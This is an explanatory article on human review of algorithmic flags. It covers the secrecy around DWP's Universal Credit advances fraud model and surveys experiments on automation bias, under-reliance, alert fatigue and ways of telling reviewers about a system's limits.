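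He also told the committee that DWP has no formal programme of random checks to measure fraud on advances, so it infers the level from its wider statistics. It does have such a programme for its main benefits, and according to NAO's *Report on Accounts* (2026), random sampling covered benefits that made up 91% of spending in 2025–26. The low-risk requests that caseworkers already review could provide at least a rough estimate of fraud on advances if DWP published how many they refuse.

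Another DWP programme, Targeted Case Review, shows why a comparison with random cases is useful. It checks existing Universal Credit claims that simple rules select as likely to be wrong. In 2024–25 its staff found errors in 20% of the claims they reviewed, while DWP found errors in 24% of a random sample checked for its annual statistics. A reviewer who saw only the first figure might reasonably think the rules work. The department told NAO that the two figures are not very comparable, because the statistics count any error over 10p while the reviews look for larger ones. That is a fair point, though DWP had itself expected the reviews to find errors in 24% of claims. By November 2026 it was testing an AI model to choose claims for these reviews, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

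### Secrecy against gaming

DWP publishes so little because it believes fraudsters would use the information. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*, the government declined to release even the results of early trials, saying they could help people "defraud the benefit system". The danger is real, as Currie and Spring note that in 2019 DWP found people sharing advice on social media about how to commit advances fraud. If fraudsters learned that the model looked for a certain pattern of bank details, they could avoid it, and the model would be left flagging honest claimants who happened to fit it.

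In December 2025 DWP published a transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, on the government's register of algorithms. DWP withheld 17 fields under section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects information whose release could hamper the prevention or detection of crime. The withheld fields include the model's design, the quantity and completeness of its training data, and how often DWP uses it.

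The argument is much stronger for some of these than for others. A list of the features the model uses would help a fraudster directly. The number of referrals would reveal the chance of being checked, and a low chance might embolden some people. But it's hard to see how anyone could evade the model by knowing that caseworkers refuse 12% of the requests it refers, or by knowing how complete its training data were.

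The department's own actions also weaken its case. It kept its early 2024 fairness analysis private because, it said, publication would make the model less effective. It later gave the Public Law Project a redacted copy, which showed disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. In July 2025 it published the next year's analysis and kept the model running.

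Currie and Spring studied 51 freedom of information requests about DWP's automated fraud detection and found that DWP had answered seven in full and 24 in part. Some people received documents that DWP had refused to others, usually because they had complained to the Information Commissioner, who enforces the Freedom of Information Act. If DWP could safely give them a redacted document, it could presumably have given it to the other requesters too.

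Selman complains that the register of algorithms has no such appeal. A department that withholds a field decides for itself whether the exemption applies, which risks departments "marking their own homework". Amnesty International told the Public Accounts Committee that DWP may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination, because the department lacks data on race and other characteristics. Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs* reports the committee's finding that only 11 of the register's 125 records mentioned fraud in February 2026.

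Members of Parliament have also had trouble getting figures. In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year, what share DWP had upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that the department doesn't use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That is consistent with the advances model, which refers requests to a caseworker for review, not a fraud investigator, but the reply gave no figures for any of the three parts of the question.

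Trendall reported in April 2026 that DWP would give details of the retraining in an "effectiveness assessment" later that year. The department sent it to the Public Accounts Committee on 10 July, and the committee published it on 3 September as DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). The calculations above use 2024–25 figures, so they describe the model before the retraining.

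### What the citizens' rights watchdog found

One outside body, the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), has seen some of the secret material. The IMA protects the rights of citizens of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein who were living in Britain before Brexit. To investigate reports that the model discriminated by nationality, it visited the department and examined classified information. It closed the matter in August 2026 without further action. According to its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA was assured by the evidence that "nationality, or similar, is not a risk factor in the model".

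That finding is compatible with a model that refers non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often. A model can use facts that vary with nationality even if nationality isn't one of its inputs. If it gave higher scores to people with a short address history in Britain, for example, it would refer more recent arrivals, most of whom are foreign. Checking the inputs rules out the most direct form of discrimination, but finding indirect forms requires comparing error rates between groups.

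The IMA went further and concluded that the citizens it protects face no increased risk of disadvantage from the model. It can't publish the evidence for that conclusion, and the fairness assessment it also considered groups all non-UK nationals together. The published figures therefore don't show whether the model refers Polish claimants more often than British ones.

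## How often do reviewers follow wrong flags or dismiss right ones?

Unlike DWP's caseworkers, most reviewers see the system's flag, and it can mislead them. A reviewer who acts on a wrong flag, for example by refusing an honest claimant, makes what researchers call an error of commission. An error of omission is missing something because the system didn't flag it. Both are forms of over-reliance, and automation bias is the usual explanation. Dismissing a correct flag is under-reliance.

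These mistakes are hard to count, because a reviewer who agrees with a wrong flag might have made the same mistake without it. To show that the flag caused the mistake, an experiment has to find out what reviewers would have decided without it.

### Twelve wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

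When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggested category that was too high, an error that can send a healthy woman for further tests.

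These figures are a poor guide to ordinary practice. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the system was simulated, that no patient depended on the answers, and that real systems are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. The right and wrong suggestions were also given on different mammograms. If the 12 with wrong suggestions happened to be harder to read, the radiologists would have done worse on them even without suggestions.

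### Testing the same cases without AI

An experiment on ear infections shows how much the difficulty of the cases can matter. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, asked 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students to look at 21 photographs of eardrums and decide whether each ear was normal, acutely infected, or had fluid behind the eardrum without an acute infection. The participants then saw the same photographs in a new order, with diagnostic probabilities from an invented AI that was wrong about three of the photographs.

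With the AI, participants were right 83% of the time when its advice was right and 25% of the time when it was wrong. This 58-point gap is almost as large as the one for Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists, but 26 points of it were there without the AI, because the three photographs the AI got wrong were harder. Without the AI, participants had been right 41% of the time on those three and 67% of the time on the other 18. Right advice therefore raised accuracy by 16 points, and wrong advice lowered it by the same amount.

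Differences in case difficulty can also hide the effect of AI advice. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 94 student and qualified radiographers on X-rays of arms and hands. They used a real model that had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations. With its advice, participants were similarly accurate whether its diagnosis was right or wrong. Unaided, however, they had been more accurate on the examinations the model got wrong (62%) than on those it got right (49%). The advice had therefore raised their accuracy by 13 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 5 when it was wrong.

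| Experiment | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice | Gap | Effect of wrong advice on the same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch, inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 60 points | Unknown |
| Dratsch, very experienced | 82% | 46% | 37 points | Unknown |
| Hedman, all participants | 83% | 25% | 58 points | −16 points |
| Rainey, all participants | 63% | 58% | 5 points | −5 points |

In Rainey's study, students lost about 10 points because of wrong advice, and qualified radiographers lost about 4. These results are rough because each participant saw only three examinations, many of them on a phone.

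### Four percentages from one experiment

Experiments also use different denominators. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports an automation bias rate of 7%, which looks low beside the mammography results but is a share of all AI-assisted assessments. In the experiment, 28 pathology specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In 38 of the 560 assisted assessments, a specialist who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer that agreed with the AI.

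The 560 assessments include all those in which the AI was right and all those in which the specialist was wrong from the start, neither of which could have produced this error. Hedman and colleagues published enough detail to show how the error rate changes with a different denominator.

| Way of counting in the ear study | Numbers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that changed to wrong after wrong advice, out of all answers | 174 of 5,439 | 3% |
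| The same answers, out of those where the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong | 174 of 322 | 54% |
| Wrong final answers, out of all answers given after wrong advice | 585 of 777 | 75% |
| Increase in wrong answers when the advice was wrong | from 59% to 75% | 27% more errors |

All four figures describe the same people looking at the same photographs. Rosbach's 7% corresponds to the 3%. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of trainees reading breast images, uses a measure closer to the 75% because it counts every answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion, including mistakes the trainee would have made anyway. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which wrong advice made an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely, close to the 27% here.

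A rate based on all cases also depends on how often the system is wrong. If Rosbach's AI had made half as many errors, the 7% would probably have been about half as large, even though the specialists would have been just as easy to mislead. The 54% better measures how easily people are misled, but it doesn't carry over to other systems either. People may follow a system more readily when it is almost always right, which an experiment with frequent errors can't show.

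Reviewers sometimes change their answers for reasons unrelated to the AI's advice. In the ear study, doctors switched from a wrong answer to the right one 44 times when the AI was also wrong. The Rosbach study had no group that repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 reversals may reflect ordinary inconsistency.

### Halfway to the advice

A reviewer doesn't have to accept advice completely for it to change the outcome. When both the person and the system give a number, researchers measure the weight of advice:

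weight = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20% tumour cells, sees the AI's estimate of 40%, and settles on 30%. The pathologist has moved 10 of the 20 percentage points towards the AI's estimate, so the weight given to the advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and a weight of 1 means adopting it.

Rosbach's specialists had an average weight of about 0.5, measured slightly differently, which means they moved about halfway towards the advice. People usually move only about 30% of the way towards someone else's advice. Moving halfway is sensible if the adviser is independent and about as accurate as the person being advised, and it brought the specialists closer to the truth. Without a time limit, their average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7.

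But one common DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so a pathologist who changes an estimate from 20% to 30% reverses the decision about whether the sample can be tested. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it was on the correct side of 25%. The AI made specialists' estimates more accurate on average. However, specialists crossed the 25% threshold to agree with the AI 67 times, and their original answer had been right in 38 of those cases.

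The specialists had only ten seconds for half of the images. There were 19 harmful reversals in each half, but time pressure made them worse. The final estimates in those cases were wrong by an average of 28 points with the time limit and 19 points without it.

### Cancers the system missed

Most of these experiments test errors of commission, or don't separate them from errors of omission. *Automation bias in action* tested omission directly. Ten readers from England's NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 sets of mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read them again with a commercial system that marked suspicious areas. The mammograms contained 40 cancers, 14 of which the system missed. For those 14, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

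Eye-tracking showed that the readers also fixed their gaze on the missed cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They seem to have searched less thoroughly where the system had marked nothing.

This is stronger evidence than a comparison between different mammograms, because the same people read the same images both times. But the researchers had deliberately filled the set with the system's mistakes. By their classification, the system correctly found nothing in only six cases and missed a cancer in 14. The absence of a mark was therefore no reassurance in this test, although in ordinary screening it would be good evidence that a woman was healthy. The readers may have relied on it out of a habit that makes sense in ordinary screening.

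### Advice from language models and text detectors

Sánchez describes a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues (2026) in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from a language model. Half got the model's ordinary suggestions. The other half got suggestions with serious errors planted in three cases, and they reasoned less accurately. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI, so the training did not fully protect them. The trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

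People may defer to advice of any kind. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming either from an AI or from a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

A flag can also affect judgements that it wasn't meant to inform. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, had 214 university teachers grade the same essay alongside a report from an invented detector of AI-written text. Teachers who saw a detection rate of 7% gave the essay an average of 73 points out of 100, and those who saw 87% gave it 61. When the report with the 87% rate also highlighted four ordinary sentences in red, the average fell to 52.

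The teachers who saw the higher rate also gave the essay lower marks for logical structure, which has little to do with who wrote it. An essay has no single correct mark, so the experiment shows that the rate influenced the teachers, not that it made their marks wrong. A fraud investigator who sees a high score and a few highlighted risk factors is in a similar position, and may start to find a customer's ordinary explanation evasive.

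### Right advice ignored

The doctors in the ear study failed to benefit from right advice more often than they were misled by wrong advice. In 1,530 cases a doctor's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, and in 746 of those the doctor's final answer was still wrong. Doctors gave up a right answer after wrong advice in 174 cases, less than a quarter as many. The 746 may be somewhat too high, because the published counts imply a final accuracy of 70% and the study reports 75%. Correcting for the difference could remove about 240 cases, but the remaining 500 or so would still be nearly three times 174.

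Right advice was six times as common as wrong advice in this experiment, so the doctors had many more chances to ignore right advice than to follow wrong advice. The same is true of any accurate system. Under-reliance can therefore do more total harm than automation bias, even if people are no more prone to it. The radiologists whom Agarwal and colleagues tested on chest X-rays also gave the AI too little weight, though it was more accurate than most of them.

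Doctors routinely dismiss warnings about prescriptions. These warnings usually come from simple rules in hospital software that check for allergies, drug interactions and unsafe doses. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs and colleagues, 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the warnings.

An override rate doesn't show how many overrides were mistakes. Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, examined a sample of overrides and judged about half of them appropriate. Doctors overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about patients with kidney problems, but 92% of the allergy overrides were appropriate, compared with only 12% of the kidney overrides. A hospital with these results needs to remove many of the allergy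 alerts and get doctors to read the kidney ones, but it couldn't tell that from the override rates alone.

### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is when people's responses weaken as they receive more alerts, especially false or repetitive ones. In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) used video recordings in a children's hospital to measure it for alarms from ordinary bedside monitors. Nurses took longer to respond to an alarm as the number of alarms needing no action in the previous two hours increased.

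Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*. For each additional reminder that appeared during a patient's visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. But their response to a newly introduced alert didn't decline over time, so they don't seem to have simply grown tired of alerts. A better explanation is that they received too many alerts at once, with too little new information in them.

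Some of what looks like fatigue may be reasonable. A nurse who has learned that an alarm is nearly always false should give it less weight than a nurse who has just arrived. But unless nurses can tell true alarms from false ones before responding, they will also respond more slowly to the true ones.

### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

Reviewers with information of their own can sometimes spot a wrong score. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a statistical model to score calls about possible child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20, and staff decide which ones to investigate. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that a technical fault had fed the model incorrect data, so staff had seen the wrong score for some calls. The researchers recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the staff's decisions.

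Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if it was a high score and declining to investigate required a supervisor's approval. They had the caller's account and could look up the family's records themselves, so they could notice when a score didn't fit the rest of the evidence.

This is unusually good evidence because staff were making real decisions and didn't know that anyone was testing them. But a "wrong" score here is one that differed from what the model would have produced with correct data. Staff would find it harder to catch an inaccurate prediction based on correct data, especially if the records they looked up were the ones the model had used.

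### When disagreeing costs extra

Reviewers may follow a flag they don't believe. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, argue that a recommendation changes both what the person deciding believes and how bad each mistake is for them. A doctor who wrongly departs from a recommended treatment may face questions that a doctor who wrongly followed it would not. The recommendation also sets a reference point, and people tend to feel a loss more strongly when it comes from departing from a default.

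A simplified version of their model extends the cost rule for thresholds. Suppose that acting on a genuine claim and missing a fraudulent one each cost 1, which puts the threshold at 50%. The model then adds an extra cost of 1 for any mistake made against the system's recommendation.

- If the system flagged the claim, wrongly dismissing it costs 2 and wrongly acting on it costs 1. The reviewer acts when the chance of fraud is above 1 ÷ 3, or 33%.
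- If the system didn't flag it, wrongly acting costs 2 and wrongly letting it pass costs 1. The reviewer acts only when the chance is above 2 ÷ 3, or 67%.

For any claim with a 33% to 67% chance of fraud, the reviewer does whatever the system indicated. This happens even when the reviewer estimates that chance accurately and takes the flag into account. To an observer, it looks the same as automation bias, but teaching the reviewer more about the system's error rate wouldn't correct it.

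Often, only one of a reviewer's choices brings extra work or the risk of a penalty. Banks fear penalties for missing money launderers, for example, which gives their analysts a reason to follow flags but no matching reason to ignore unflagged customers. A busy doctor who overrides a drug alert has nearly the opposite incentive, because accepting the alert means rewriting the prescription, while overriding it usually has no consequences for the doctor.

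### Do people and AI do better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people without it. But they did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, which is usually considered a small effect. Organisations therefore can't count on the combination to outperform both, though they often assume it will.

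The losses came in tasks that involved making decisions, and results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating something, such as text. The combination of person and AI tended to outperform either alone when people were better than the AI, but adding a person when the AI was better tended to make the result worse than the AI's own.

The experiments in this section, with one more trial, show both patterns.

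| Experiment | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear infections (Hedman) | 64% | 86% | 75% |
| Arm and hand X-rays (Rainey) | 52% | 57% | 61% |
| Written diagnostic cases (Goh) | 74% | 92% | 76% |

Sánchez reports finding only one randomised trial on open-ended diagnosis, by Goh and colleagues (2024), shown in the last row. Fifty physicians worked through complex cases with their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, an OpenAI model now well out of date. Access to the model made almost no difference to their scores, although it scored far higher on its own. Nobody measured why, but the physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

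The radiographers in Rainey's study did slightly better with the AI than they or the AI did alone, even though the AI was poor. They tended to be right where it was wrong, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes. In the ear study, either the doctor's unaided answer or the AI's was right in 92% of cases, so a doctor who always knew which one to believe would have scored 92%. Doctors using the AI actually scored 75%, less than if they had copied its answer every time.

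Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis used AI systems that are now several years old. If newer systems outperform their reviewers more often, the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found suggests that more human-AI combinations will perform worse than the AI alone. A fraud queue or a hospital may still need a human reviewer for other reasons, such as phoning the customer or spotting a kind of case the system was never tested on. Sánchez's review, from October 2026, also found clear benefits in large trials of cancer screening, where the AI marks a specific spot that a doctor can quickly inspect.

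### What predicts each failure?

Sánchez suggests that the difference depends on how easily a person can check the output. Looking again at a marked spot on a scan takes seconds, but checking a written diagnosis takes nearly as much work as making one. That would explain why physicians gained so little from GPT-4, and it fits the case of the hotline staff, who had their own evidence to compare with the score. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

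Experienced reviewers are less likely to follow wrong flags. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine readers examined brain scans, including some on which an AI had falsely marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel). In 30 readings of those scans, the inexperienced readers rated 19 as unremarkable without the AI but only seven with it. The very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both with and without it. Even the most experienced radiologists showed automation bias in another study, for which AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports rates of 30% for them and 42% for the least experienced.

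In the study by Hedman and colleagues, wrong advice misled even the most experienced doctors. On the three photographs with wrong advice, those doctors' accuracy fell from 56% to 36%, and medical students' accuracy fell from 35% to 17%. Experience helped, but the experienced doctors still lost just over a third of their right answers, compared with about half for the students. These figures contradict the paper's statement that incorrect suggestions did not mislead its most experienced doctors.

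Experience may also make people dismiss correct advice. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested software that suggests whether a child's records point to autism. When the suggestion was wrong, clinicians still in training got none of their four decisions right, while fully trained clinicians got four of six right (67%). When it was right, the trainees got 11 of 16 right (69%) and the fully trained clinicians got 9 of 16 (56%). The contrast is striking, but it rests on few decisions, and the second gap is a difference of only two.

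Doubt about their own judgement also leads reviewers to defer to the AI. Rosbach's specialists relied less on the AI when they had been more confident in their unaided estimates. Hedman's doctors were less confident about the three photographs the AI got wrong, even before they saw its advice. If a system tends to fail on cases that people also find difficult, reviewers will be most willing to accept its advice on the cases where it is more likely to be wrong.

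Precision probably has a strong influence on which way a reviewer errs. In the benefits office with 575 flags, a reviewer who closed every file unread would be right about 495 of them, or 86%. At the Singapore bank where analysts confirmed 89% of the alerts on suspected money mules, an analyst who confirmed every alert unread would look just as accurate. The same person could therefore learn to dismiss flags in one job and accept them in the other. Overall accuracy would look good in both, and the mistakes would fall on the few flags that were right at the benefits office or wrong at the bank.

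## Does telling reviewers about a system's limits improve their decisions?

Reviewers who follow wrong flags and dismiss right ones might decide better if they were told how often the system is wrong, how sure it is about the case, where it tends to fail and why it raised the flag. Researchers have tested the effect of giving people several of these kinds of information, though often with members of the public instead of professionals. Some studies measured only whether people trusted the system more, not whether they decided better.

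How much such information can help depends on whether reviewers more often reject good advice or accept bad advice. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied how dermatologists responded to an AI's advice. When the dermatologist was wrong and the AI was right, the dermatologist adopted the right answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases. When the dermatologist was right and the AI was wrong, the dermatologist kept the right answer in 487 of 569 cases. A warning that made these doctors more sceptical could therefore have prevented at most 82 wrong answers, while information that persuaded them to accept good advice could have prevented up to 1,245.

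### Can people work out a system's accuracy?

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, gave American online workers two prediction tasks. In one, 1,156 people estimated the chance that a defendant released before trial would be rearrested or miss a court date. In the other, 732 people estimated the chance that a borrower would default. Each person assessed 40 real cases, and most saw a statistical model's estimate for each case. Afterwards they rated the model's accuracy and their confidence in their own decisions.

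Higher ratings did not go with better performance, whether the participants' own or the model's, in any of the five groups that saw the model's estimates. In a few groups, higher ratings went with worse performance. For example, the more confident participants in two of the loan groups made worse predictions.

This was a hard test because everyone saw the same model, and its accuracy varied between participants only with the cases they drew. Four of the five groups also never learned what happened to the defendants or borrowers. The fifth group learned the outcome after every case, but its members couldn't rate the model's accuracy either.

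Learning the outcomes also made that group's predictions worse. In the table, each prediction's score is 1 minus the squared difference between it and the outcome, so a perfect score is 1.

| Task | People alone | People with the model's estimate | The same, plus the outcome of each case | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.751 | 0.803 |
| Loans | 0.757 | 0.802 | 0.779 | 0.823 |

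The feedback removed nearly all the model's benefit in the first task and about half of it in the second. Green and Chen found that participants' behaviour changed sharply after they saw the outcome of the first case. A borrower either defaults or doesn't, so an estimate of 30% always looks somewhat wrong afterwards, and participants began to predict 0% or 100% more often. Suppose ten borrowers each have a 30% chance of defaulting, and three do. Predicting 30% for each scores 0.79 on average. Predicting 0% scores only 0.70, although it looks exactly right seven times out of ten.

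A benefits reviewer could overreact in the same way. If one flag in seven is right, there is about a 40% chance that the next six flags will all be wrong. A reviewer who gives up on the system after six false flags has learned very little about its accuracy. Totals over several hundred cases would be a much better guide.

People may also apply a model's estimates unevenly. Some of Green and Chen's participants saw the estimate with no explanation or feedback. When it was higher than people's unaided guesses, these participants moved about halfway towards it for Black defendants but only 12% of the way for White ones. Knowing the model's overall accuracy wouldn't correct this difference.

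### Stated error rates

An organisation can tell reviewers how accurate the system is. In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) did this in three experiments, and also gave participants training and a summary of their own results. When people had both the system's accuracy and their own results, they tended to use the algorithm selectively instead of always or never.

A reviewer's own error rate matters as much as the system's. Deferring to a system that is wrong 20% of the time helps a reviewer who is wrong 30% of the time, but hurts one who is wrong 10% of the time. Few professionals know their own rate. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI, and none of those studies tested the effect of giving clinicians feedback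 on their performance.

In one study in that review, clinicians who were shown the AI's performance figures trusted it more. More trust would be an improvement if they had trusted it too little before, as the dermatologists seem to have done, but not if they were already following its mistakes. The review also covers studies of whether clinicians who knew more about AI made better decisions with it. One found no effect, and another found they did worse.

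Physicians interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) wanted to know a system's error rates and false positives before relying on it. A radiologist also complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know", a problem that an overall error rate would not fix.

Reviewers who aren't told a system's accuracy may still form a view of it over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system as it introduced an AI that flags pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year.

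The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right. But each radiologist's monthly workload also nearly doubled, which could have made them more likely to agree with it, and the study didn't compare radiologists who had different information about the system. Some rejected half of the AI's positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them. If they were reading similar scans, both rates can't have been appropriate for the AI's accuracy, so at least some radiologists hadn't learned how much to trust it.

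### Confidence in the case at hand

A confidence figure for each case should be more useful than an overall error rate, because it suggests which cases need a second look. Only two of the 45 studies reviewed by Jackson and colleagues tested one. The first, on computer readings of heart traces, found that clinicians made better diagnoses when they could see how certain the computer was. But their performance fell when the computer reported high certainty, perhaps because they stopped checking. The second study found that when the AI was unsure, experts benefited from an explanation of its advice but non-experts didn't.

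Showing probabilities on the screen didn't improve the average performance of Agarwal's radiologists. The doctors in the ear-infection study also saw probabilities, and they improved but still did worse than the AI.

Showing reviewers an AI's uncertainty can raise their overall trust in it. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (2026), nine physicians assessed an AI's outlines of diseased areas on spinal scans. When they could also see how uncertain the AI was, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and they spent about 39 seconds on each review instead of 45. Trust rose most among the junior doctors. Faster, more trusting reviews are useful if the outlines are good, but they could also let more bad outlines through.

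Confidence figures lead to worse decisions when they are wrong. In the five-bin table of benefit claims, the model gave its top 50 claims an average score of 90%, but only 64% of them were fraudulent. Suppose a reviewer working alone judges 75% of such claims correctly. Seeing 90% on the screen, the reviewer sensibly defers to the system and gets 32 of the 50 right, instead of 37 or 38. If the screen had shown 64%, the reviewer would have relied on their own judgement. A figure that is too low leads reviewers to reject advice that is better than their own judgement.

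Even a well-calibrated figure helps in this way only if reviewers know how reliable their own judgments are, and having an AI may make that harder to assess. The clinicians in Leroy and colleagues' autism study tended to be more confident when they had the software's suggestions, though the difference could have been due to chance. Their confidence wasn't related to whether the suggestion was right. Leroy and colleagues are now changing the software to display its certainty.

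### Prediction sets

Prediction sets, which list plausible answers, have some of the best experimental support, though the participants were members of the public. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for about a fifth of a second, picking the emotion in an online comment, or saying what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. In each task, a third of the people worked without the model's help, a third always saw its three likeliest answers, and a third saw a conformal prediction set, which was shorter when the model was more confident.

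Both kinds of list came with the same stated chance of including the right answer, such as 92% in the emotion task, but people did better with the conformal sets in all three tasks. The advantage over the fixed lists was 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a medium effect. In the emotion task, people were right 59% of the time with conformal sets and 55% with fixed lists.

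Most of the benefit came from sets with a single answer. Cresswell and colleagues tested this by giving another group slightly longer sets from the same model, with the same stated reliability. Accuracy in the emotion task fell to 57%, mainly because fewer sets had only one answer.

But a prediction set with one answer looks much like ordinary advice, and no group in the experiment saw the model's top answer with a confidence figure. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a prediction set is better than a simple probability. The model alone also did better than people with prediction sets in two of the three tasks, scoring 67% on emotions. For objects the model was bad at recognising, such as bandages and batteries, its prediction sets tended to make people less accurate than they were without help.

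*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that there is no single best way for a person to use a prediction set. In the bone marrow example, the software listed every cell type with a probability of at least 30%. The pathologist would see the same list of two types whether the probabilities were 52% and 48%, which is nearly a toss-up, or 69% and 31%, which clearly favours one type. With calibrated probabilities, the pathologist could use the cost rule to decide what to do in each case.

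Long lists can also waste an expert's time. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* (2026) compared prediction sets for cervical samples with the labels several experts had given each sample. The sets reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones, which a doctor would have to rule out.

A fraud flag has only two possible answers, so a prediction set that contains both "fraud" and "genuine" rules out neither, and the reviewer would learn more from the score. Prediction sets are more useful for a diagnosis with ten candidates, where ruling out seven helps.

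### Describing where the system fails

A vendor could also tell reviewers which kinds of case the system gets wrong. In an earlier example, 200 claims each scored 30%, but the true fraud rate was 18% among employees and 42% among the self-employed. If missing a fraud is as bad as making three needless checks, the office should check any claim with more than a 25% chance of fraud.

A reviewer who knows only the score checks all 200 claims, and 140 of those checks are needless. One who also knows about the two groups checks only the self-employed, which leads to 58 needless checks and 18 missed frauds. Each missed fraud is as bad as three needless checks, so these mistakes are equivalent to 112 needless checks. Telling the reviewer about the groups therefore reduces the harm from mistakes by a fifth without any change to the model.

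This works because the reviewer can see who is self-employed. A warning that the system "may be less accurate for unusual claims" would be much harder to use, since the reviewer would have to guess which claims count as unusual for the model. The sepsis model is a more realistic example. Its alerts were weakest for patients over 69, and a description that says so is useful because a nurse always knows whether a patient is in that group.

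Training on a system's errors should help for the same reason if the errors follow a pattern that people can recognise. General teaching about AI is less promising. A 20-hour course didn't fully protect the physicians in Qazi's trial from wrong advice. In one study covered by Jackson and colleagues, teaching mental health professionals about AI didn't change how much they trusted it.

### Explanations for fraud analysts

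Many systems list the features that raised or lowered a score, such as a new delivery address or an unusually large order. Two experiments tested whether these explanations help professionals. Both involved the same three fraud analysts and the same online retailer, and both used payments the model was uncertain about, because the retailer approves or declines the clearer ones automatically.

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (*How can I choose an explainer?*, 2021) first showed analysts only the payment details, then added the model's score, and then explanations from one of three common methods. The score made the analysts faster but much less accurate. Explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy, but the gain was small enough to be due to chance.

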